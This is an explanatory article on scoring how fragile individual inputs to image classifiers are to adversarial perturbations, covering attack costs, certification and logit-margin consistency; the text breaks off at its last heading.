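# Scoring how easily each input to a deployed model could be attacked

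## What makes a single input fragile

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "yield" for a photograph of a road sign. Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, and a small deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a network output a different label. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists some applications where this matters: sign and pedestrian recognition in self-driving cars, filters that screen uploaded images, and face or voice checks that control access.

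On the same network, a tiny alteration can change one image's label while another image keeps its label under every alteration of that size. An unmodified input is fragile if a small change would flip its label; papers also call such inputs non-robust or vulnerable. An operator who could identify fragile inputs as they arrive, with little computation, could send them to a person or a slower check.

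### From pixels to a label

A network classifier works in two stages. Nearly all the layers belong to the feature extractor, which turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), its last-layer features. A linear stage then computes one raw score per class, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted label ŷ(x) is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The top probability, here 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability, the most common measure of a model's confidence. The gap between the two largest logits, here 2, is the logit margin, the main candidate for a fragility score that takes little compute. Both come from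 a single pass through the network, but neither is a distance in the space of images, which is what fragility depends on.

### The distance to a different label

Much of the evidence on fragility comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A change δ to the image is a list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

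The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, adopted the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs in ImageNet. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. The two CIFAR budgets allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to move halfway across its range.

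Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the definition that the rest of the subject needs. A model is ε-robust at a point x if every x′ within distance ε of x gets the same predicted label as x. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that breaks this:

d_in(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }

An input is fragile at budget ε when d_in(x) ≤ ε. The definition compares one prediction with another and doesn't use the true label, so it applies to new, unlabeled inputs.

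For a linear classifier, the input margin has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes, the input has two numbers, the winning class leads by a score gap of 2, and the difference between the two classes' weights is (3, −1). A change (δ₁, δ₂) to the input then changes the gap by 3δ₁ − δ₂, and the label flips once the gap has fallen by 2. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may move each number by at most t, and the best attack lowers the first by t and raises the second by t. This reduces the gap by 4t, so the margin is 2/4 = 0.5. Under ℓ2, the smallest change that flips the label points directly opposite the weight difference. That change is (−0.6, 0.2), so the margin is its length, 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. In general, the margin is the gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference, which is the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget and the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget. With a budget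 of ε = 0.55, this input is fragile under ℓ∞ but robust under ℓ2, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated.

The same formula helps explain why images are so easy to attack, since small changes in the right directions add up across many pixel values. If the linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and each weight difference has an absolute value of only 0.05, the absolute values sum to 153.6. An ℓ∞ change of 0.013, or a little over 3/255, is then enough to close a gap of 2.

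### Attacks that follow gradients

In a deep network the slope of the gap varies from place to place, and nobody can compute the exact input margin in reasonable time. Researchers search for label-flipping changes instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss (the training error) with respect to the input, which shows how raising or lowering each pixel value would affect the error. It moves every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction, clips back anything that has left the budget, and repeats:

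x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the clipping operation. In the two-number example, with α = 0.1 and the search starting at the input itself, each step lowers the gap by 0.4 and the fifth step reaches the boundary. With a budget of 0.4, clipping stops the search while the gap is still 0.4. The attack fails, which is correct because no change within that budget reaches the boundary.

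On a real network, a successful attack proves that an input is fragile, but a failed one may only mean that the attack searched badly. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with searches of different lengths, all at the same perturbation budget. Accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. At least a tenth of the images therefore withstood the single step but were still fragile. Any input margin found by an attack is thus an upper bound on the true margin. Each step also requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so few live systems could attack each input as it arrives.

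The network in that experiment was itself adversarially trained with PGD. In this kind of training, the developer attacks each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues described this as two nested problems, in which the attack maximises the loss within the budget and the training minimises that worst-case loss. Adversarial training leaves a model with fewer fragile inputs but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Their accuracy averaged 87.5% on unmodified images, about 7.6 points below ordinary training of the same or a closely related architecture, and 53.4% under attack at 8/255.

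### Why a model's average does not settle one case

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and still labels correctly under every change within the budget. In practice, it is measured with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. In April 2026, the best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The difference, about 20 percentage points, is the share of images that the model labels correctly only when they are not attacked.

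So about one image in five is classified correctly but is fragile, and robust accuracy doesn't identify which ones. It gives the same odds to every new image, whether the image is close to a decision boundary or far from one. Ngnawé and colleagues describe this as the difference between a global property of the model and a local property of one input. Robust accuracy also isn't exactly the share of robust inputs, because it counts every misclassified image as a failure, including those whose wrong label no small change would shift. And since attacks can miss, measured robust accuracy tends to be too high. The leaderboard's second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack suited to its design, a difference of 218 images in a test set of 10,000.

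On an ordinarily trained model, the difficulty is different because practically every correctly labeled image is fragile. The leaderboard's example has 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. An older copy of RobustBench also lists it at 0.00% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Input margins still differ from image to image, but nearly all fall below the budget, so flagging every image would work about as well as the best possible score.

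Moving the cut-offs can restore a contrast between robust and fragile inputs. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, did this with ordinarily trained CIFAR models. They called an image attackable if the smallest label-flipping change was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39, and left the images in between unclassified. They chose those values from distances measured with a one-step gradient attack, which overstates the distance when a longer search would find a smaller change that flips the label. Their "robust" images are therefore relatively hard to attack, but would not necessarily withstand a determined attacker at the usual budgets. This is the main reason most of the evidence on fragility scores comes from adversarially trained image classifiers, which have many robust inputs as well as many fragile ones.

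### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An operator might want to know whether an input is fragile, whether somebody has already tampered with it, whether the model's prediction is wrong, or whether the input is unlike anything in the training data. Each question has its own literature, and a score that works well for one can fail for another.

A photograph of a stop sign that a network labels correctly, but only narrowly, is fragile even though it has not been tampered with, misclassified, or drawn from outside the kind of data the network was trained on. If a network labels a cat as a dog with high confidence, the image may be far from any decision boundary and therefore robust, even though the label is wrong. A fragility score cannot expose that error because, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a fragile input may lie on either side of the boundary. For some misclassified images,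 a tiny change would even correct the label. Photographs of house numbers are unlike the training data of a CIFAR-10 model, which has no class for digits, but that alone does not determine how far each one is from a change of label.

Tampering is the hardest to distinguish from fragility, since the two overlap in practice. An attacker who can change an image only slightly cannot push it far past the decision boundary, so successful adversarial examples tend to land close to it. Zhang and colleagues use this to detect attacked inputs. A score that measures closeness to the boundary will often flag both attacked images and fragile clean ones, and the operator can't tell from the score which is which.

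### How to tell a good score from a bad one

A fragility score is useful to the extent that it ranks inputs in the same order as their input margins. Suppose we have used an attack to measure the margins of six inputs, the budget is 8/255, and a low score should mean that an input is fragile.

| Input | Input margin (in units of 1/255) | Fragile at 8/255? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes | 0.4 |
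| B | 5 | yes | 1.1 |
| C | 7 | yes | 2.3 |
| D | 10 | no | 1.6 |
| E | 14 | no | 3.0 |
| F | 20 | no | 4.2 |

The score swaps C and D but puts everything else in the right order. Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair in the two columns. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are in the same order and one is not, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 ≈ 0.87. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and an unrelated score gives about 0.

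AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only pairs of one fragile and one robust input. It is the probability that the fragile one has the lower score. Here that is true of 8 of the 9 pairs, so AUROC is 0.89, while random scores would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that fragile inputs tend to get higher scores than robust ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) report that maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.37 for detecting attacked images at a budget of 2/255, so the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. For spotting wrong predictions on clean data, the same measure beat the score they were testing, which takes more compute.

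AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how precision changes as more inputs are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are fragile, and recall is the share of fragile inputs that are flagged. Flagging from the lowest score upward catches A and B with no mistakes, but catching C also means flagging D, which is not fragile, so precision drops to 3/4. Averaging the precision at each fragile input gives (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.92. The chance level for AUPR is the share of fragile inputs in the data. Ngnawé and colleagues give it as 0.5, which holds only when half the inputs are fragile. If nine in ten are fragile, a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.9.

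FPR@95 is the share of robust inputs falsely flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones. With three fragile inputs, that means catching all three, so the threshold must rise to 2.3. D is then falsely flagged, and FPR@95 is one in three. The measure depends heavily on the few fragile inputs that are hardest to catch, which makes it the closest of these figures to what an operator would experience.

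All of these metrics except τ depend on the budget. If the budget is raised to 12/255, D becomes fragile too. The two misordered inputs, C and D, are then both in the fragile group, so AUROC rises to 1 and FPR@95 falls to zero, while τ stays at 0.87. A score can therefore have a high AUROC at one budget and still misorder inputs elsewhere in the ranking.

The idea of predicting fragility without carrying out the attack is about as old as the systematic study of attacks on deep networks. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) argued that a predictive measure could let a defender identify vulnerable inputs in advance, and they proposed one called adversarial distance. It is calculated for an image X and a target class t, using the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel. A pixel is useful to the attacker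 if changing it would raise the output for t and lower the combined output for the other classes. The adversarial distance A(X, t) is one minus the share of useful pixels, so a value near 1 indicates that it is hard to make the network misclassify the image as t.

They tested the measure on a small network that reads handwritten digits, counting altered pixels to get the size of an attack instead of using ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Averaged over 1,000 images, the measure varied across pairs of digits in a pattern similar to the difficulty they had found by actually attacking. But averages over pairs of digits cannot show whether the measure correctly ranks two images of the same digit, as a score for single inputs must.

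## What it costs to attack or verify every input

An operator could attack each input as it arrives instead of predicting how vulnerable it is. Ngnawé and colleagues reject this for live systems because it takes too much time and computing power. Both depend on the method and are easiest to count in passes. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get its logits. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse to get the gradient and usually takes longer.

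Suppose a forward pass takes 5 ms and a backward pass 10 ms. Each step of PGD then takes 15 ms, and 50 steps take 750 ms. Some random starting points don't lead to a successful attack, so careful testers repeat the search, and ten restarts of 50 steps take 7.5 s. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms per frame, enough for the ordinary prediction and one attack step. The logit margin, by contrast, needs only a single subtraction on numbers the model has already computed.

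### What AutoAttack adds up to

AutoAttack, the test used for the robust accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard, runs for far longer than 50 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a test with no settings for the user to adjust, because many published defences had looked strong only under poorly tuned attacks.

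Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. APGD begins with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped rising, and resumes from the best point it has found. APGD-CE runs once for 100 iterations with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With cross-entropy, rounding can turn the gradient into zeros when the model gives its predicted class a probability very close to 1, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Targeted APGD therefore uses a ratio of gaps between logits, which doesn't change if every logit is multiplied by the same constant. It targets nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 iterations each.

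FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, also with nine target classes and 100 iterations per class. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to the image, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 forward passes.

An APGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, and Croce and Hein describe APGD as the fastest of the attacks. Even if a FAB iteration took no longer than an APGD iteration, an input that withstood all four attacks would need 6,900 forward and 1,900 backward passes, or 53.5 s at the speeds assumed above. Square Attack takes nearly half of that time.

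Researchers often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. According to the paper, attacks on fragile images often succeed early, and extra steps on robust ones rarely change the result. At 40 steps, one APGD run takes 0.6 s instead of 1.5 s. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a larger speedup from a different attack, BETA, which ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average and gave similar estimates of robust accuracy for the top RobustBench models. A fivefold speedup helps a researcher with thousands of images to test, but the check in the example would still take about 10 s.

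### Measuring the distance itself

AutoAttack tests whether it can flip an input's label within a single perturbation budget. To measure an input's margin, a researcher needs a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. Most of the best attacks used most of that allowance. In the running example, 1,000 passes in each direction would take 15 s. The five best ℓ∞ attacks in *AttackBench* took between 8.8 and 12.4 s when run on CIFAR-10 images one at a time on a V100 graphics card, so the speeds assumed in the example are realistic for hardware of that kind.

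Attacks built for a fixed perturbation budget can also measure distance if they are run repeatedly. The AttackBench procedure starts at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and doubles the budget after each failure. For an image whose margin is 5/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, which places the margin between 4/255 and 8/255. Six more attempts, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow the interval to a sixteenth of 1/255. All ten attempts must fit within 2,000 passes, so each one is fairly short.

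Some methods estimate the margin with much less computation, but they are less accurate. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close its changes came to the smallest change that any attack had found for the same image. An attack that always matched the smallest change would score 100%. The leading ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 scored above 97%. A one-step gradient attack with a search over budgets scored 62.9%, but needed only 40 forward and 20 backward passes, or 400 ms in the example.

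Running more passes doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On ImageNet, one implementation of APGD scored 97% under ℓ∞ and another scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the weaker one used cross-entropy by default, while the stronger one used the logit ratio. A researcher who chose the library with the weaker implementation would have recorded input margins that were much too large.

### Paying for a guarantee

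To prove that an input is robust, an operator needs a certificate, a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. The method that scales most easily to large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It builds a new classifier from the old one. The new classifier's label for x is the label that the network gives most often to copies of x with random Gaussian noise. If the network gives that label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change of ℓ2 length below

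R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from a sample, typically of about 100,000 copies. Certifying a large radius requires a large sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.9931, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 3.81σ. A hundred times the work therefore increases the largest radius the method can certify by about 55%.

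At 5 ms each, 100,000 forward passes take 500 s, or more than eight minutes. The passes don't depend on one another, so several machines can share them, which shortens the wait but not the total work. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't show whether the original network's prediction is fragile.

| Check on one robust input | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time at 5 ms and 10 ms |
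|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | none extra | none | almost nothing |
| PGD, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 0.75 s |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 500 | 500 | 7.5 s |
| Minimum-norm attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15 s |
| AutoAttack | at least 6,900 | at least 1,900 | at least 53.5 s |
| Randomized smoothing | 100,000 | none | 500 s |

Exact verification has no row in the table because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. A verifier tries to prove that the predicted class keeps its lead over every other class for all inputs within the budget. It begins by working out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value a unit could take. Suppose that a single input value t can vary between −1 and 1, and that the gap between the top two classes is

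1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

where ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. Each ReLU term is at most 1, so the simplest bound says that the gap is at least −0.5, which proves nothing. But the two terms can't both be positive. If the verifier treats t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0 as separate cases, one term vanishes in each, the gap is at least 0.5, and the proof is complete. This technique is called branch and bound. Every further split can double the number of cases, and a real network may need a great many splits.

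### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best current evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verification tools on the same tasks and on rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

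In a 2026 competition between verification tools, one set of tasks used two CIFAR-100 networks with roughly 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Each tool had 100 seconds per image for 200 images, chosen after the designers had removed those that a basic bounding method could verify. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of the 200, proving 127 robust and finding a label-flipping change for the other 33. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 158.

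A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows that the time goes into proving inputs robust rather than finding fragile ones. It runs PGD and then computes bounds without any splitting. On these networks it found 33 label-flipping changes, as many as the winner, but didn't prove any image robust.

Verifiers can now settle most of these hard cases on networks of a few million parameters, if they have a minute or two per image. The WideResNet-28-10 models common in robustness research have about 36 million. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also included VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but only for 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The designers of its two vision transformers considered the architecture so hard to verify that they shrank each model to fewer than 80,000 parameters.

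Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. For another set of tasks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to produce certifiable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 s per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of machine time and produced no result. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% on the networks trained for a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 to 14.3% on one trained for 2/255. The networks at 8/255 had about 57% accuracy on unmodified images, and the verifier could certify a correct label for about 35%. Both figures are far below the clean and robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, although that model's robust accuracy is based on failed attacks rather than proofs.

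Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from α,β-CROWN. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations, so a proof can be unreliable for an input extremely close to the edge.

### Why robust inputs take longest

An attack can stop as soon as the predicted label changes, so the most fragile inputs take the least compute to check. On a robust input, the attack has to run every step of every restart. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a single gradient step reduced accuracy by about three quarters as much as 20 steps of PGD did.

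Early stopping saves time only on inputs where the attack succeeds. Suppose that 30% of inputs are fragile and the attack breaks them after ten steps on average, while it fails on the rest after ten restarts of 50 steps. The fragile inputs take 150 ms each on average and the robust ones 7.5 s, for an overall average of about 5.3 s. If better training reduces the fragile share to 10%, the average rises to about 6.8 s, so a more robust model takes longer to check this way. Early stopping helps a minimum-norm attack less, because the attack still has to look for a smaller change after it first flips the prediction.

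After all this work on a robust input, the operator has only a failed attack, and how strongly that suggests robustness depends on the model. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that accuracy was 44.75% after APGD-CE alone and 44.04% after all of AutoAttack, so the first 100 iterations had found nearly all the images that AutoAttack could flip. On a network trained with adversarial interpolation, the figures were 71.40% and 36.45%. An operator who relied on APGD-CE there would have classified about a third of all images as robust when another attack in the set could flip them.

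The most extreme case was a network with a discontinuous activation function, which makes gradients unreliable. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 79.28%, and FAB failed to change its prediction on any image it had labeled correctly. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack ten restarts of 10,000 passes each, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. That search used 100,000 forward passes on each image that survived, as many as randomized smoothing uses, but gave no guarantee of robustness.

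### The case for attacking live inputs anyway

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, detected adversarial examples by attacking each incoming image and counting the steps until its label changed. They reasoned that an image just pushed over a decision boundary is easy to push back. In one version of the detector, they recorded the counts for 1,000 ordinary images and flagged any new image whose count was unusually low by comparison. They preferred counting steps to measuring seconds because timings varied too much with the state of the computer.

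The table gives results for the basic iterative method, an attack much like PGD but without the random start. The times are calculated from the average number of model queries, assuming each query is one gradient step that takes 15 ms.

| Data set | Steps, attacked image | Steps, ordinary image | Time, ordinary image | Attacked images caught | Ordinary images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 148 | 2.2 s | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
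| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 0.98 s | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 0.06 s | 95.2% | 89.6% |

These checks are much faster than AutoAttack, and the ImageNet one would suit many live systems. However, ordinary images take longer than attacked ones, and they make up most of the traffic in a typical service. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping at a maximum number of steps and accepting any image that hasn't flipped by then. Their CIFAR-10 threshold was 35 steps, so stopping there would limit each check to about 525 ms. The error rates wouldn't change, because an image that reaches the threshold passes whether or not the attack continues. By comparison, they needed about 1,150 s per CIFAR-10 image to compute CLEVER, an estimate of the input margin based on sampled gradients.

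The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks because the detector may wrongly flag up to a quarter of ordinary images. The detector also did worse when the model was poor. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, the AUROC for images altered by a one-step attack was only 0.71. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ordinary images that were almost as easy to flip as the attacked ones.

More importantly, the detector was built to find tampering. The low step counts on ImageNet suggest that nearly every image is fragile on that model. Two steps may be enough there to separate attacked images from ordinary ones, but not to identify robust ones. On an adversarially trained model, many inputs would reach the step cap.

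Unlike a score, a successful attack on a live input gives the operator an altered image, which proves that the input is fragile and shows which other label the change produces. An operator who can't get gradients, perhaps because another company hosts the model, can use an attack that needs only the output labels. One that Zhao and colleagues tested took an average of 744 queries per ordinary CIFAR-10 image, or about 3.7 s at 5 ms per query.

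### When the answer can wait

Attacking every input is practical when nobody is waiting for the result and the number of inputs is limited. A team testing a model before release, or a hospital rechecking a day's scans overnight, can spend 10 s on each image. Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB without a distance limit on 10,000 test images per model, using one graphics card. Processing that many images one at a time, at 10 s each, would take about 28 hours.

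Batching can considerably reduce the average time per image, because a graphics card can process many images at once. Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images 128 at a time. Batching doesn't make a single attack finish sooner, since each step depends on the gradient from the step before. Restarts are independent, so a card with spare capacity could run ten at once in little more than the 750 ms that one takes.

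At high volume, the total computation becomes the main obstacle. A service that classifies a million images a day needs about 1.4 hours of forward passes at 5 ms each. Attacking every image for 7.5 s would take 87 days of computing for each day of traffic, or 87 machines running constantly if each handled one image at a time. Attacking only some inputs would take less computing, but the operator would first need a quick way to choose them.

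## The logit margin and the condition under which it tracks distance

The logit margin is the natural first choice for that quick selection. If i is the predicted class, it is

d_out(x) = f_i(x) − max_{j≠i} f_j(x)

Some papers, including *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama's *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), start from the logit of the true class instead. This margin is negative when the model is wrong and requires a label for every input, so it suits training better than live use. Ngnawé and colleagues start from the logit of the predicted class, which requires no label and gives a positive margin except in an exact tie.

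Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warned that a margin measured on a network's outputs is very different from one measured on its inputs. To use the output margin in place of the input margin, we need to relate logits to distances between features, and those distances to distances between images.

### From logits to distances between features

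The last stage of the network is a linear classifier that takes features as its input, so the margin formula for linear classifiers applies to it exactly. Write z for the features h(x). The boundary between classes i and j consists of all feature vectors that give the two classes equal logits, and its distance from z is

d_ij(z) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q

Here ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures distance between features. The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all other classes.

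The class with the second-largest logit doesn't always have the nearest boundary. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 1, and the first class's weight vector is 4 away from the second's and 10 away from the third's, then the input is 2/4 = 0.5 from the boundary with the second class but only 3/10 = 0.3 from the boundary with the third. The logit margin of 2 is computed from the second class, even though the third class's boundary is nearer.

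If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by feature margin. Every logit gap is then divided by the same constant C, so the runner-up class has the nearest boundary and the feature margin is d_out(x)/C.

Small departures from equal spacing have a limited effect on the ranking. If the distances between weight vectors all lie between C_min and C_max, the feature margin lies between d_out/C_max and d_out/C_min. Two inputs can swap places in the ranking only if the larger logit margin is at most C_max/C_min times the smaller. If the distances vary by 10%, for example, only inputs whose logit margins are within 10% of each other can swap.

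Ngnawé and colleagues measured how much the approximation affects the results by scoring the same images with the logit margin and with the exact feature margin. On 13 adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, the two margins gave almost the same results, with τ differing by at most 0.01 and FPR@95 by at most 0.8 percentage points. On 13 CIFAR-10 models, the exact margin lowered FPR@95 on 12 of them, and the average reduction across all 13 was 2.3 points. The largest improvement was from 30.9% to 25.7%.

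Ngnawé and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-100 but understates it a little for CIFAR-10. They also defend the approximation because it is faster. Finding the minimum over all the other classes can take a second, while the logit margin takes microseconds. Much of that computation seems avoidable, because the weights don't change after training. An operator can calculate the distances between them once (45 for ten classes, 4,950 for a hundred) and store them, so each new input needs only one division for each of the other classes. For a model with few classes, the exact feature margin is probably worth computing.

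Even an exact feature margin only measures distance in feature space. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) explains that a network distorts distances when it maps inputs to features, so training methods that widen margins in feature space don't necessarily maximise them in input space.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as their input margins: for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

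d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) ⇔ d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

The relationship between logit margin and distance doesn't have to be linear, and the units don't matter. If a developer doubles every logit, all the logit margins double and the order of the inputs stays the same. For the same reason, a logit margin of 3 on one model can't be compared with a logit margin of 3 on another.

The definition covers every possible input. Nobody can check them all, so Ngnawé and colleagues estimate the degree of consistency by calculating Kendall's τ on a test set.

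Their theorem connects margin consistency to the operator's task of separating fragile inputs from robust ones. For any finite set S of inputs, a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget ε, there is a logit-margin threshold λ that separates the two groups without error. This means that the inputs in S with d_out ≤ λ are exactly those with d_in ≤ ε.

**Margin consistency gives a perfect threshold.** Let x₀ be the fragile input in S with the largest input margin, and set λ = d_out(x₀). Every robust input in S has a larger input margin than x₀, so an input x in S is fragile exactly when d_in(x) ≤ d_in(x₀). By margin consistency, this is equivalent to d_out(x) ≤ d_out(x₀) = λ, so the threshold λ classifies every input in S correctly. The published proof assumes that S contains at least one fragile input. If S contains none, λ = 0 works because it flags nothing.

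**Without consistency, some budget has no perfect threshold.** Suppose x₂ is closer to a change of label than x₁, so d_in(x₂) < d_in(x₁), but the model puts them in the wrong order, with d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂). If the budget is ε = d_in(x₂), then x₂ is fragile and x₁ is robust. Any threshold that flags x₂ must be at least d_out(x₂), so it also flags x₁.

The second proof misses one case. Suppose two inputs both have an input margin of 6/255, but their logit margins are 1 and 3. This violates the definition, which requires inputs with equal input margins to have equal logit margins. But the two inputs are fragile at the same budgets, so at every budget a threshold of either 0 or 3 classifies both correctly. For a fixed collection of inputs, the converse therefore holds only if their input margins are all different. Otherwise, perfect separation guarantees only that an input with a strictly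 smaller input margin than another also has a strictly smaller logit margin.

The gap closes if the model's inputs include all possible images and its logits vary continuously. Moving the input with the logit margin of 3 very slightly towards its nearest boundary then reduces its input margin to just below 6/255 but keeps its logit margin close to 3. The moved input is nearer the boundary than the other input but has the higher score, so the original argument applies. On a test set, exact ties between measured distances should be rare enough to ignore.

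### A failure with three inputs

Real models aren't perfectly consistent, and a single misplaced pair can defeat every threshold. Consider inputs P, Q and R with these margins:

| Input | Input margin | Logit margin | Fragile at 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4/255 | 1 | yes |
| Q | 6/255 | 3 | yes |
| R | 10/255 | 2 | no |

At a budget of 8/255, a threshold of 3 flags both fragile inputs, P and Q, but also wrongly flags R. A threshold of 1 does not flag R but misses Q. A threshold of 2 misses Q and wrongly flags R. Of the three pairs, P–Q and P–R are in the right order and Q–R is not, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

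Whether a threshold can separate the fragile inputs from the rest depends on the budget. At 5/255, only P is fragile, and a threshold of 1 separates it from the others. At 10/255 or above, all three are fragile, and a threshold of 3 classifies them all correctly. Separation fails only for budgets from 6/255 up to but not including 10/255, where Q is fragile and R isn't.

An operator usually cares about one budget, so the theorem requires more than a particular deployment needs. It also covers only perfect consistency. Ngnawé and colleagues expect the degree of consistency to determine how well the logit margin detects fragile inputs, which is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

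### Why a Lipschitz bound leaves the order open

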